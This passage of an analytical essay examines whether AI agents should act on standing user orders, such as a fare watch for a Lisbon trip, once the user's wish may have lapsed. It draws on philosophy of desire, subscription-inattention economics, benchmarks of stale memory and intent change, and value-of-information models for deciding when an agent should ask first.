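All this assumed that the March wish did not depend on still being held when it was fulfilled. Parfit thinks many of the desires we expect to enjoy fulfilling do depend on this, because fulfilling them would give us no satisfaction once we no longer had them.

On McDaniel and Bradley's theory, every desire has an object and a condition. When the condition fails, the desire is *cancelled*, meaning it is neither satisfied nor frustrated. They compare this to a conditional bet that is off because its condition was not met. If the user's order always meant "book it if I still want to go", her March wish is cancelled by November. A prior-desire theorist could then no longer complain that the agent had deprived her of something by asking her first.

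Chappell suggests finding out whether a wish is conditional by asking the person who has it. For example, Chappell wants an ice cream later if he still feels like it. If someone asked whether he wants to get it even if he no longer feels like it, he would answer "of course not!" Most people planning a holiday would probably say the same about their trip.

In *Theorizing about Desire* (2008), Chappell reports Liz Harman's suggestion that a child's wish to be a fireman is unconditional but not carefully thought through, since the child assumes he will still want the job as an adult. Chappell prefers to call the wish conditional, because this explains why someone who loses the wish is no worse off for never becoming a fireman.

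Harman's description may well fit the user, who probably never wondered in March whether she would still want to go. If it does, a prior-desire theorist could say that the trip benefits her. But she would have added the condition that she still wants to go as soon as anyone asked, so her failure to think of it is a poor reason to spend her €80.

Shaw doubts that we need a special category of cancelled desires. Suppose Tom wants to eat, loses his appetite, and then eats anyway to avoid offending his host. McDaniel and Bradley think it would be wrong to say this satisfied his earlier desire. Shaw replies that "satisfied" has more than one meaning. Tom ate, so what he wanted came about, but eating did not end his desire as it normally would, because the desire had already ended.

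Shaw suggests that people use "unconditional desire" to mean a desire that still gives a reason for action when it is past. If so, defending a prior-desire view by stipulating that the user's wish was unconditional would be close to circular, because the stipulation would already imply that her wish still matters in November, at least as a reason for acting. Chappell's question avoids this problem because the user can answer it in March without any view about reasons or well-being.

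### Choo's dilemma

Choo uses a dilemma to answer a possible objection to treating Gary's posting to Japan as evidence against prior-desire views. If wishes about the future are usually conditional, Gary may gain nothing from the posting only because he wanted to live in Japan on the condition that he would still want to when the time came.

1. Suppose that all desires about the future are conditional on lasting. Then nobody can satisfy one after losing it, because its condition has failed. Gary gains nothing, and neither does anyone else in his position.
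2. Suppose instead that some are unconditional. Then we can stipulate that Gary's was one of these. Choo thinks it still seems that living in Japan does not benefit him.

Choo leans towards thinking that some desires are unconditional. He wants to take care of his wife when he is old, whether or not he still wants to by then. Parfit's examples support this view. Someone who believes that death is the end can still have wishes about what happens afterwards, and these can't be conditional on the person still having them when they come true.

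Choo also argues that his own view would have an advantage if all such desires were conditional, since it implies that nobody benefits in these cases. This does not seem to be an advantage, because a prior-desire theorist would agree that nobody benefits if no lapsed desire could ever be satisfied. Having no cases to apply to would not make her view false.

The dilemma therefore depends on how we react to a Gary whose wish was unconditional, and it is hard to be sure we are imagining him correctly. Choo has a clear reason to want to look after his wife regardless of his later feelings, because she will need him. It is harder to see why a young man who loves Japanese culture would want to live in Japan even if he came to find it boring, so readers who judge that Gary gains nothing may be implicitly treating his wish as conditional. A fairer test would give him a reason, such as a promise to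 himself not to let his life be shaped by whatever was convenient at thirty. It would then seem less obvious that the posting does nothing for him.

### Orders that fit neither reading

Most standing instructions that aim at the user's own enjoyment, such as those for holidays, concert tickets, restaurant tables or digests of available flats, probably apply only while the user still wants the result. An agent that interprets its instructions in light of what the user would wish can assume this condition even if the user hasn't stated it, though the agent may still reasonably believe that the condition is met.

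Instructions that serve other people are different. Suppose that in March the user also told her agent to give €50 each year to a fund that restores Lisbon's old tiles. If asked then whether the payments should continue after she lost interest, she could hardly have answered "of course not", because the tiles will still need restoring whether or not she cares about them. But she probably didn't mean to commit herself to paying for life either.

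Parfit discusses a donor of this kind. For fifty years his two strongest desires are that Venice should survive and that he should help save it, and he regularly pays into a preservation fund. He wants both things whether or not he will go on wanting them. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about the city. If his past desires count as much as his present ones, and longer-lasting desires count for more, it could be irrational for him to stop paying, even though he has only a few years to live and will never want to contribute again. Parfit thinks this may embarrass anyone who holds that we should give equal weight to all our desires, whenever we have them.

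The donor wanted the tiles to survive, and she wanted to be one of the people who saved them. The first desire may be unconditional, but it is not about her own life, and some desire theorists don't count such desires toward a person's well-being. The second is about her life, but she may well have wanted that only for as long as she cared. If so, the yearly payment does her little good once she has lost interest, even on a prior-desire view. The best reason to continue it is that the fund does good work, and it is up to her whether to pay for that.

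### A bad week in November

Desires also weaken and recover. Suppose the user has wanted to go to Lisbon all year, but in the week when the fare falls she has a cold and a deadline, and the trip barely appeals to her. The agent books the flight, and by the time she travels two weeks later she is as keen as ever.

Concurrentism handles this case well. She still gets the full 15 units for three days in Lisbon, because her desire has recovered to a strength of 5 by then. But if the trip falls in the bad week, when her desire has a strength of 1, she gets only 3. Mariqueo-Russell argues that such brief changes should not matter so much. On the simple form of concurrentism he criticises, a writer benefits much less from finishing a book if the wish to finish it weakens just before the last word.

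He proposes that the benefit should depend on the desire's average strength over its lifetime, and that longer-lasting desires should count for more. Suppose the user's desire has lasted 250 days, with a strength of 5 on 243 of them and 1 on the other seven. Its average strength is about 4.9, so the seven weaker days make almost no difference. To keep old, weak desires from outweighing new, strong ones, he suggests that each further day should add less than the one before.

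This proposal has two versions, and Mariqueo-Russell doesn't choose between them. One lets a desire count after it has gone, which makes it a prior-desire view. The other requires the desire to exist at the same time as its object. On that version, a desire that has weakened to almost nothing can still bring a large benefit, but one that has disappeared brings none. This is a problem when a desire fades gradually. The user's interest in the trip may dwindle over months, yet its benefit to her would drop suddenly to zero on a day that nobody could identify.

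His proposal also ignores whether a desire is growing or fading. Suppose one user's desire for a trip falls steadily from 6 to 2 by the time of the trip, while another's rises from 2 to 6 over the same period. Both desires average 4, so on his proposal the trip is equally good for both users. Under simple concurrentism, a three-day trip is worth 6 units to the first user and 18 to the second. Mariqueo-Russell thinks we favour the rising desire because fulfilling it usually feels better, which a desire theorist should not treat as decisive. But anyone who thinks a good thing must appeal to the person when she gets it will find simple concurrentism closer to the truth here.

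A better defence of concurrentism is that her desire may not have weakened. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a parent who is tired or in low spirits may do less for a child without caring any less about the child's welfare. A cold and a deadline could similarly make it harder for the user to feel or act on her wish. Franklin-Hall describes a more serious case. Jay, who abandoned his family, longs for his daughter's forgiveness. She leaves a message forgiving him, but he is so ill that the call only annoys him, and he dies without recovering. Franklin-Hall thinks we should ask how Jay would have responded if he had felt better. A concurrentist can accept this by counting a person's settled attitudes instead of her moods, but then one week's indifference is not enough to show that the user has given up on Lisbon.

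### Values revised and values lost

Franklin-Hall mainly discusses people with dementia, and whether what they used to value still affects what is good for them. By valuing something, he means judging it worthwhile for oneself, given one's character and circumstances. He thinks that when someone's values change, we should normally go by the new ones. If we weighed the old judgement against the new one, as though the person still held both, we would not be taking their change of mind seriously.

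On Franklin-Hall's view, a person has revised a value only if she is *answerable* for the change, meaning that it makes sense to ask her why her view has changed. She must still be able to understand and appreciate what she used to care about, and dementia can take that ability away. Franklin-Hall imagines Ms. Henderson, who for years gave part of her income to her church and intended to do so for the rest of her life, but can no longer understand the commitment. She has not revised this value, so it can still affect what is in her interests, even while she cares about other things.

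Memory loss alone does not make a person's earlier values override her present ones. Someone with amnesia may not know what she used to value, but if she can still consider the reasons for it, her present values are the ones that count. The same is true of someone who lets an old commitment fade because she is busy with other things. Franklin-Hall says she is still answerable for letting it fade, provided that she could have reflected on it.

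The user who lost interest in Lisbon therefore counts as having revised her view, even though she never made a decision. One might object that her view hasn't changed, since she still agrees that the trip sounds nice. Parfit would say that she has lost a desire without changing her mind. Franklin-Hall could reply that the relevant question is whether she thinks the trip is worthwhile for her now, which she could answer if asked. This reply is more convincing for commitments that people have thought about than for a passing wish to see a city, which may never have involved such a judgement.

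His account makes the most difference in the case of the yearly donation. If a healthy donor has gradually stopped caring about the tile fund, then on his account she no longer benefits from her agent's payments. If dementia has left her unable to understand why she cared about the tiles, the payments may still be good for her, particularly if they don't interfere with what she cares about now.

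## How often instructions outlast wishes, and whether agents can tell

The differences between these users matter in practice only if lapsed goals are common. Nobody appears to have counted forgotten instructions to AI agents, but economists have studied the similar case of subscriptions that people keep paying for after they stop valuing them. Computer scientists have begun to test whether AI systems notice when something a user told them earlier is no longer true.

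### What happens when a payment card expires

Subscriptions renew automatically, so a payment doesn't show that the customer still wants the service. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, studied what happens when a bank replaces a card that has expired or gone missing. The customer usually has to give the subscription company the new details, or the subscription ends. If unusually many customers leave at that point, the extra ones had been paying for something they would not take the trouble to choose again.

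The study uses records from a large American card network for 2017 to 2021 and covers ten services, including entertainment, security and newspapers. The main sample has 635,021 subscriptions on cards that banks replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after the customer signed up. About 2% of the original subscribers left in an ordinary month, compared with about 8% in each of the two months around a replacement. So roughly 12% of the original subscribers left during those two months but would otherwise have kept paying. At one service, more than 30% of subscribers left around the time of the replacement.

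These people were still using their cards, since their spending on groceries and petrol returned to its earlier level. Some may have moved a subscription to a different card, which the data would not show because they do not link a person's separate accounts.

To estimate how long people pay for services they no longer value, Einav and colleagues use a simple model. Let v_t be what the service is worth to a subscriber in month t, minus its price. It changes from month to month:

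v_t = ρ × v_{t−1} + ε_t

Here ρ is the share of last month's value that carries over, and ε_t is a random change. A fully attentive subscriber would cancel as soon as v_t fell below zero. The subscriber in the model reviews the subscription each month with probability λ, and always reviews it after a card replacement. This resembles tacit abandonment, because the value can drift below the price without her deciding anything.

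The average estimate of λ is 0.18, so a typical subscriber reviews the subscription about once every five and a half months. Estimates for single services range from 0.04 to 0.50. This inattention raises the average service's revenue by 87% compared with full attention. At the service with the largest effect, subscriptions last 14.2 months on average, but would last 3.9 months if customers reviewed them every month.

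People might instead know that they no longer want a service but find cancelling it a chore. A second model based on that idea implies that revenue rises by 120%. It fits the data nearly as well as the first, so the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more, and cite a survey in which nearly 90% of people underestimated what they spent on subscriptions. The second model also works only if cancelling is sometimes implausibly burdensome.

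In *Discussion*, a set of slides about the study, Strulov-Shlain infers that much of the sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be their customers. That may be a little strong, because about 20% of the accounts that dropped a service for at least two months returned to it within the study's 25 months. Some of the people who left when their card changed may still have wanted the service and not got round to entering the new number.

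### How far a subscription resembles an order to an agent

The weekly digest of Lisbon flats is much like a subscription. It keeps coming until the user stops it, and ignoring it takes less effort than cancelling it. The fare watch is different because the user sees nothing until the fare falls and the agent has spent her €80, whereas a subscriber can notice the charge on her statement every month.

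Suppose she had the average subscriber's 0.18 chance of reviewing her order each month. If she lost interest at the end of September and the fare fell at the end of November, the chance that the order was still in force would be 0.82², or about 67%. After six months, it would be about 30%. She has no monthly charge to remind her, so the real figures could well be higher.

Other differences make subscriptions worse than orders to agents. Subscription sellers gain when customers forget, and some make cancelling difficult, whereas a user can usually cancel an order to her agent in a sentence. People also seem to foresee part of the problem. Einav and colleagues cite an experiment by Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain in which fewer people signed up for a European newspaper when the subscription would renew automatically. Users might be similarly wary of giving an agent an order with no end date.

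The card data are also an imperfect measure of lapsed goals, because a subscriber's v_t can fall below zero while she still likes the service, just not enough to pay for it. She is then closer to the user with the new job, who would still love to see Lisbon but has a better use for her leave. The study is good evidence that people leave paid arrangements running for months after they would have ended them, but weaker evidence of how many had lost the desire altogether.

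When a payment card is replaced, the customer in effect has to confirm the subscription again, though only by accident. Einav and colleagues estimate that making customers choose again every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue that comes from inattention, assuming that prices and the people who sign up stay the same.

### A broken leg and a cycling commute

An agent could do better than a subscription company, because it may see the user's messages and remember her earlier conversations. But it would have to recognise when a new remark undermines an old one. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 invented scenarios. In one, a user says he enjoys cycling to work every day. Months later he says he broke his leg playing basketball, and does not mention cycling. A good assistant should work out that he won't be cycling to work for a while.

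In some scenarios the later remark concerns the same fact as the earlier one, as when a user who earlier said they lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, like the cycling case, the later remark is about something else that affects the old fact. Chao and colleagues placed both remarks in a long history of unrelated conversations, up to 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and then asked each system three kinds of question. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best of the nine language models they tested.

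| Kind of question | Example | Correct when the remark concerns the same fact | Correct when it concerns a related fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question about the old fact | Does the user still commute by bike? | 92% | 69% |
| Request that takes the old fact for granted | Since he rides every day, make a maintenance plan | 30% | 14% |
| Ordinary request that depends on the new fact | Suggest a commute plan for this week | 71% | 55% |

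The average of these six figures is 55.2%. GPT-5.4 averaged 15.7%, and most of the add-on memory systems scored below 10%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually identified an outdated fact when asked about it, but mostly went along with requests that assumed the fact was still true. An instruction to book a flight similarly assumes that the user still wants to go. An agent might therefore book a flight to Lisbon even if it would correctly answer, when asked, that the user no longer wants to go.

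Forgetting does not explain most of these failures. The memory system LightMem retrieved the newer remark in 77.5% of cases where the request assumed the old fact was still true, but still gave a wrong answer in 99% of those cases. When a new remark arrived, LightMem often retrieved the old memory it conflicted with, but marked only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update. It kept the rest alongside the new remarks without identifying which were current.

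Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that makes this decision as soon as new information arrives. It looks for old memories that the information might affect and marks each one as current, out of date or uncertain. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, it raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It was particularly good at rejecting false assumptions, with 78% and 75% correct, but scored only 32% and 43% on ordinary requests, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own. So a system can mark a memory as out of date and still fail to plan accordingly.

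*STALE* is a fair test of whether an agent would notice that the user with the new job has no leave to spare. A simple loss of interest is harder to detect, because nothing has happened to the user that she would mention.

### Changing the task during a conversation

In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied changes that users state openly. Their benchmark, IntentFlux, starts from tasks with checkable answers, such as writing code, solving maths problems and querying databases. A simulated user turns each task into a conversation by adding, replacing and withdrawing requirements until only the original task is left. Zhang and colleagues included a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade, so an agent that still follows it loses marks.

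All eight models did much worse in these conversations than when they received the final task directly. In the hardest version, the rate of fully correct answers fell from 60.8% to 22.4% for GPT-5.4, from 59.2% to 18.4% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 63.2% to 26.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether long conversations are difficult for models even when the user doesn't change their mind. They gave one model, Qwen3.5-122B, the final task at the start, followed by as many messages as in the version with revisions, all confirming that nothing had changed. Its average score, which includes partial credit, was 0.734, compared with 0.778 when it received the task in a single message and 0.469 when the user kept revising it. Most of the loss therefore comes from the revisions, or from having to piece the task together, rather than from the length.

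They also tried a fix called StateForge, which keeps an up-to-date list of what the user currently wants and removes conclusions that depended on withdrawn requirements. On conversations of medium difficulty, it raised the same model's score from 0.367 to 0.467. A perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549, still far below 0.778. Apparently, old messages can mislead a model even when it has an accurate list of what the user now wants. It is unclear how much the list itself contributes, because in a separate comparison a plain recap using the same amount of computation did about as well.

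When the simulated user withdrew a requirement, agents often left it out of the final answer. In tasks that involved calling software tools, a common mistake was to put a replacement value in the wrong place. Agents may therefore be better at following a plain instruction to drop something than the overall scores suggest.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) looked at larger changes. Its simulated users reveal details gradually, revise them, and sometimes switch to a related task. After six such changes, GPT-5.5's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. Task switches caused most of the drop. GPT-5.5 scored 87.5% after two switches and no other changes, compared with 97.0% after two revisions.

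Tack and colleagues also asked an older model, GPT-5.1, to state after each message what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time after one revision, but 89% after one switch and 82% after two switches. On database questions with switches, reminding GPT-5.5 of the user's exact current request raised its accuracy from 65% to 75%, though it scored 80% when it received the request in one message.

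A switch is the closest thing in that study to giving up a goal, but it is very different from dropping one without saying so. The user announces the switch with a phrase such as "Now let's think about this", and the new task reuses part of the old one. For example, someone who finds a restaurant and then asks the agent to book a table has changed tasks but still wants dinner.

### Why the retractions in InterruptBench leave the task standing

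Web-browsing agents face a further difficulty because they may have filled in forms or opened pages by the time the user changes her mind. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) built InterruptBench to test this in *When Users Change Their Mind*. They took 165 web tasks, such as finding a route on a map or a product in a shop, and used a language model to split each into an opening request and a later message. The later message usually arrives when the agent is about 60% of the way through, and may add a requirement, correct a mistake or retract something.

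The retractions remove only details of a task, so they don't test how agents handle a lapsed goal. Zou and colleagues wanted to reuse the answer key for the original tasks, so the opening request and the later message together had to mean the same as the original task. They therefore added an extra condition to the opening request and had the later message remove it. If the message withdrew the whole task, there would be nothing to check against the answer key.

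When the message corrected a mistake, agents that never received it almost always failed. When the message retracted a detail, agents that never received it did notably better than those that missed a correction, and receiving it mainly helped agents finish sooner. With a lapsed goal, however, an agent that misses the retraction does exactly what the user no longer wants, and finishing sooner makes things worse.

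Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the six models, eventually completed about 55% of the tasks after a message that added a requirement. Zou and colleagues describe one failure that would also matter for standing instructions. A user asks an agent to compare walking and driving times to a university, then adds that the journey should start at Randyland. The agent leaves the old starting point in the web form, so its answer describes the wrong journey. Similarly, an agent might reply sympathetically when its user mentions that she has lost interest in Lisbon, but leave the fare watch active in another part of the system.

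### Agents that wait for the right moment

The tests so far take place within a conversation or a single job. *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChronosBench, a benchmark that is more like a fare watch. A simulated user wants to buy a car, find a house or book tickets, but nothing on offer suits them. The agent sets a reminder with a condition and goes dormant. When the market changes, the system wakes the agent, which must either tell the user about a suitable offer or stay silent.

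In the harder cases, the user's wishes also change. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 98% of the simple cases but 72% of the harder ones. Shi and colleagues trained a version of the open model Qwen3-32B on similar conversations, and its completion rate rose from 17% to 85%. There are only 54 harder cases, so these figures are rough.

Shi and colleagues explicitly assume that the user announces the change right after the agent's first follow-up, and that the core of the request usually stays the same. For example, someone who wanted a chair still wants one, but with new features. The agent counts a task as abandoned only when the user refuses, expresses disappointment or asks it to cancel. An agent can also pass the tests of staying silent without considering whether the user still cares, because the right answer depends on whether the offers meet the user's conditions.

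*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) comes slightly closer to testing what agents do when a user drops a goal. It tests whether agents carry out delayed tasks, such as taking medicine at nine in the evening, during a simulated week full of other activities. Eleven of the planned changes affect tasks the agent has already been given. Six reschedule a task, three override one and two cancel one. Averaged over eight models, agents carried out fewer than half of the changed tasks at the right time in every set-up. That figure excludes cancelled tasks, because they are never due. If an agent wrongly carried one out, the error would be counted only among its other unwarranted actions. With only two cancellations, both explicit, the benchmark provides little evidence about dropped goals.

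Designers of memory for such agents mostly assume that a task stays wanted until something shows otherwise. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe PRO-MEMORY, a system that stores each intention with its goal, any condition for acting, and links to the messages that support it. It keeps an intention however long the user goes without mentioning it, and deletes it on evidence that she has withdrawn it or that a one-off task has been fulfilled. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, PRO-MEMORY raised the score on Liu and Gabriel's test from 0.52 to 0.76 and more than halved the rate of false alarms. The system might well delete the Lisbon order if it saw photographs from the trip in June, but for the user who lost interest it would find no such evidence and would keep the order.

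*StreamVibe* (2026) describes an agent that watches video and keeps a standing request active after each report until the user explicitly cancels it. *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (2026) describes the trouble with such designs in robots. One set of robot software could hold a request to bring Bob a bottle until it found Bob, but it generally could not recognise that a task had become unnecessary. The paper recommends recording whether a task should still be pending separately from whether the robot can now do it. Similarly, a fare of €80 shows that an agent can book a flight, but not that the user still wants it.

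### What the tests leave out

For each of the six main tests, the table shows how the agent could learn of the change and what it still has to do afterwards.

| Test | How the agent could learn of the change | What remains to be done | Language models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | A remark about the user's life | Answer in line with her new situation | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4 and 5.4-nano, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3.5 (two sizes), MiniMax-M2.5 |
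| Zhang and colleagues | Stated edits to the request | The final version of the task | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2, HY3, Qwen3.6 Plus, Qwen3.5-122B |
| Tack and colleagues | Stated revisions and switches | The last task | GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, Mistral Large 3 |
| Zou and colleagues | A message partway through | The original web task | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5, Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Large 3 |
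| Shi and colleagues | The user's reply to a follow-up | A similar purchase on new terms | GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, Qwen3 (two sizes), Llama 3.1 8B |
| Liu and Gabriel | A stated update | The changed task, except in two cancellations | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and Small, Qwen3 (three sizes) |

In every test, the agent receives some message about the change, and in nearly all of them the task continues afterwards. There appears to be no published test in which a user abandons the whole goal without saying so. *AgentAbstain* (2026) examines when agents should decline to act, including when instructions are ambiguous or contradictory and when actions are irreversible with serious consequences. The order to book a flight under €90 is clear and consistent, and losing €80 is a minor loss, so an agent could do well in all of those categories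 and still book the unwanted trip.

Programmers often keep a file of standing instructions that a coding agent loads with every job. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes experiments in which one line of such a file was out of date and nobody corrected it. Agents followed an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and an outdated procedure in 55 of 80, almost always without mentioning the instruction file. In a third case, the line gave the wrong location for a file, but it misled agents in none of the 84 runs because they had already found the right file. In all three cases the programmer still wanted the job done, and only the directions for doing it were outdated. Even so, the results suggest that agents tend to trust an old instruction unless the job itself quickly leads them to something better.

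None of the six tests in the table includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, and newer models may well do better. The evidence of progress from these tests is mixed. When requests changed, GPT-5.5 was correct on 57% of web searches, up from 34% for GPT-5.1, but on 80.5% of school maths problems, down from 82%.

### How much an agent could learn from silence

A more capable model can help only if there is something for it to notice. Let L mean that the user has lost interest, and S that she has said nothing about Lisbon since March. By Bayes' rule, the odds that she has lost interest, given her silence, are

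P(L | S) / P(not L | S) = [P(L) / P(not L)] × [P(S | L) / P(S | not L)]

Suppose the agent estimates, from the age of the order alone, a one in three chance that the user has lost interest, which is odds of 0.5. Suppose too that 90% of people who lose interest say nothing. People who are still interested also have little reason to say anything, since they have already given the order, so perhaps 80% of them are silent too. The user's silence then raises the odds only to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.8, or about 0.56, which is a probability of 36%. Eight months of silence therefore give the agent almost no information, however well it reasons.

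The agent could learn more from her behaviour. Suppose 80% of those who have lost interest in Lisbon also stop opening the digest of flats, compared with 20% of those who still want to go. If she has stopped opening it, and this is independent of whether she talks about the city, the odds that she has lost interest rise fourfold to 2.25, or a probability of 69%. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates that an agent's chance of detecting tacit abandonment depends on whether the user leaves evidence that people who still want the result usually don't, and on whether the agent may look at it.

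To test properly whether agents can tell when a user has stopped wanting a result, researchers would need to learn what the user wants without revealing it to the agent. Simulated users are poorly suited to this because whoever writes the simulation decides what evidence a change of mind leaves. Researchers could instead recruit people who give agents real instructions, wait some months, and ask each person privately, just before the agent would act, whether they still want the result. They would have to count the wanted tasks that an agent drops as well as the unwanted ones that it completes, because otherwise an agent that never acted would get a perfect score.

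## When an agent should ask before acting

An agent that can't tell from the evidence whether its user still wants a result can ask her. The question takes some of her attention, so it is worth asking only if her answer could change what the agent does and that choice matters enough to justify interrupting her.

### The value of a question

Let p be the chance that the goal has lapsed. Let B be the net value of completing the task if it has not lapsed, L the loss from completing it if it has, and c the cost to the user of dealing with a question. Finally, let b be any benefit that a prior-desire view credits to completing a lapsed goal. The agent's options are then worth

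Act = (1 − p) × B − p × (L − b)

Ask = (1 − p) × B − c

Drop = 0

The second line assumes that the user answers promptly and truthfully and that the agent does what she says. Subtracting it from the first shows that asking beats acting when

p × (L − b) > c

B doesn't affect the choice between asking and acting, because a user who still wants the trip gets it in both cases. It matters only when the agent is choosing between asking and dropping the task.

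The numbers for the Lisbon booking have to be invented. Suppose that half of all goals like this one lapse within six months, half of the rest in the next six, and so on. After eight months, the probability p that the goal has lapsed is about 0.60. Suppose also that a trip the user still wanted would be worth €150 more to her than it costs, that she would lose the €80 fare on an unwanted booking, and that answering a question takes attention she values at €2.

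| Benefit from the old wish (b) | Book without asking | Ask first | Drop the task | Asking beats booking from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €11 | €58 | €0 | About a week after the order |
| €60 | €47 | €58 | €0 | About four weeks after the order |
| €80 | €60 | €58 | €0 | Never |

If satisfying the old wish has no value, as concurrentism and Choo's view imply, asking is far better than booking outright. Asking is still better if satisfying the old wish is worth €60. At €80, that value exactly offsets the lost fare, so asking prevents no loss and costs €2.

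With these figures, people who accept different theories of well-being would agree about whether to ask unless b is above about €77, which is more than half of what the trip would be worth to someone who still wanted to go. Some prior-desire theorists could accept a figure that high, since on the measure Lin leans towards, losing interest makes no difference to the benefit. Asking is still better under a more optimistic estimate of p. If the chance that she has lost interest is only one in three, asking is worth about €25 more than booking.

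This calculation assumes that b can be subtracted from a loss she suffers now. On the time-of-desire view, the benefit belongs to the previous spring, and if Dorsey is right that prudence may ignore past benefits, the agent should set b to zero in November. Baber and Lin place the benefit during the trip, so they can more easily weigh it against the fare, though they would still have to put a price on it. Anyone who puts permission first will say that no value of b can override a refusal.

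LookOut, a Microsoft program from the late 1990s, used this kind of reasoning. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes how it read a user's email and offered to put appointments in her calendar. It estimated the probability that she wanted an appointment, then compared the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing. The program does nothing if the probability is below a lower threshold, acts if it is above an upper one, and asks if it is in between. For the Lisbon booking with b at zero, the thresholds are a 1.3% and a 97.5% chance that the user still wants to go. If the fare falls in the first week after the order, the agent should book. From then until about three years after the order it should ask, and after that it should drop the task without asking.

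*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this approach to language models. The agent considers the possible answers to a question, calculates how much knowing the answer would improve its decision on average, and asks the question if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, the agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

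However, an agent can only use this method to value information about possibilities it has considered. In the flight test, the agent had to predict which of three flights a user would prefer, and the user always preferred one of them. An agent that gives no weight to the possibility that the user has stopped wanting to travel will calculate that asking about it has no value, even if its arithmetic is correct.

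### Why the digest may never merit a question

Suppose each unwanted digest of Lisbon flats costs the user two cents in attention and usage allowance, while a question costs her €2. Even if the agent were certain she had lost interest, weekly digests would take nearly two years to cost her as much as one question. On a prior-desire view, asking is even less worthwhile, because any benefit from fulfilling her old wish offsets the two cents.

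An expiry date, like the one in a payment mandate, suits the digest better. If the digest stops while she still wants it, she misses a list or two before she notices and restarts it. A cancel link in each issue is even less trouble, since she can ignore it until she wants to use it. But she no longer opens the issues, so the link would have to be visible without opening them. The agent could also stop after ten unopened issues and say so in the subject line of the last one. If she likes having the list without reading it, she can reply to get it back.

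For the flight, asking the user before booking is better than letting the order expire. If the fare fell six months after the order, when half of users would still want the trip, asking would be worth €73 and an expired order would be worth nothing.

### What a question costs

In the model, c is the same for every question, but some questions are harder to answer than others. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) counts each question as one unit of effort, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is avoidable, for instance because the user has already answered it or the agent could look up the answer. When people compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, their judgment of which took more effort matched this measure 75% of the time.

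The study tested eight language models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. Agents limited to between one and three questions took up 36–73% less of the user's attention and kept 86–94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions, so many of the questions agents ask add little. GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than twice as much reward per unit of attention as any other model.

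Checking each proposed question against a memory of the user's earlier answers, and blocking those already answered, saved a further 13%. For a standing instruction, though, this check could block a question the agent needs to ask, because the March order looks like an answer to whether the user still wants to go to Lisbon. The problem did not come up in the study because the memory lasted for only one session. An agent that works for months would have to treat old answers about what its user wants as less reliable than old answers about facts such as her date of birth.

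A user with twenty standing instructions also has limited attention to divide among them. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time. Each agent lacks a piece of information and can search for it, ask the person for it, or work on other parts of its job. They prove that no rule that scores each task separately is always best, because which question the person should answer first depends on which others are waiting. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18–31% below that of three common rules for when to ask.

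In their model, an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because it can keep working while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. A fare watch could work the same way. The agent could ask when the fare first comes within €20 of the €90 target, instead of waiting until it drops below the target, which might happen at three in the morning. If the agent then found photographs from a trip in June, it could withdraw the question and close the order.

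An agent soon gains little by continuing to search for the answer. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the user's messages reveal whether she still wants to go, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding the evidence if it exists. The first search has a 15% chance of success. By the formula Wang and colleagues use, the second has about a 9% chance and the third about 5% if the earlier ones fail, because each failure makes it more likely that there is nothing to find. Someone who lost interest without noticing has probably left little evidence, so the agent should search briefly and then ask.

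An agent may need to ask more than once during a job with many steps. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and Gupta, 2025) compared confirmation during a job with confirmation only at the end. Of the 48 participants, 81% preferred being asked along the way, which also reduced task time by 13.54%. The participants were catching the agent's mistakes, not reconsidering their own goals, but the timing also matters when users may no longer want the result. An agent that spends weeks planning a family reunion should check that the family still wants one before it starts collecting deposits.

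### Approvals that nobody reads

A question protects the user only if she reads it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term *approval fatigue* for when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention to what they approve.

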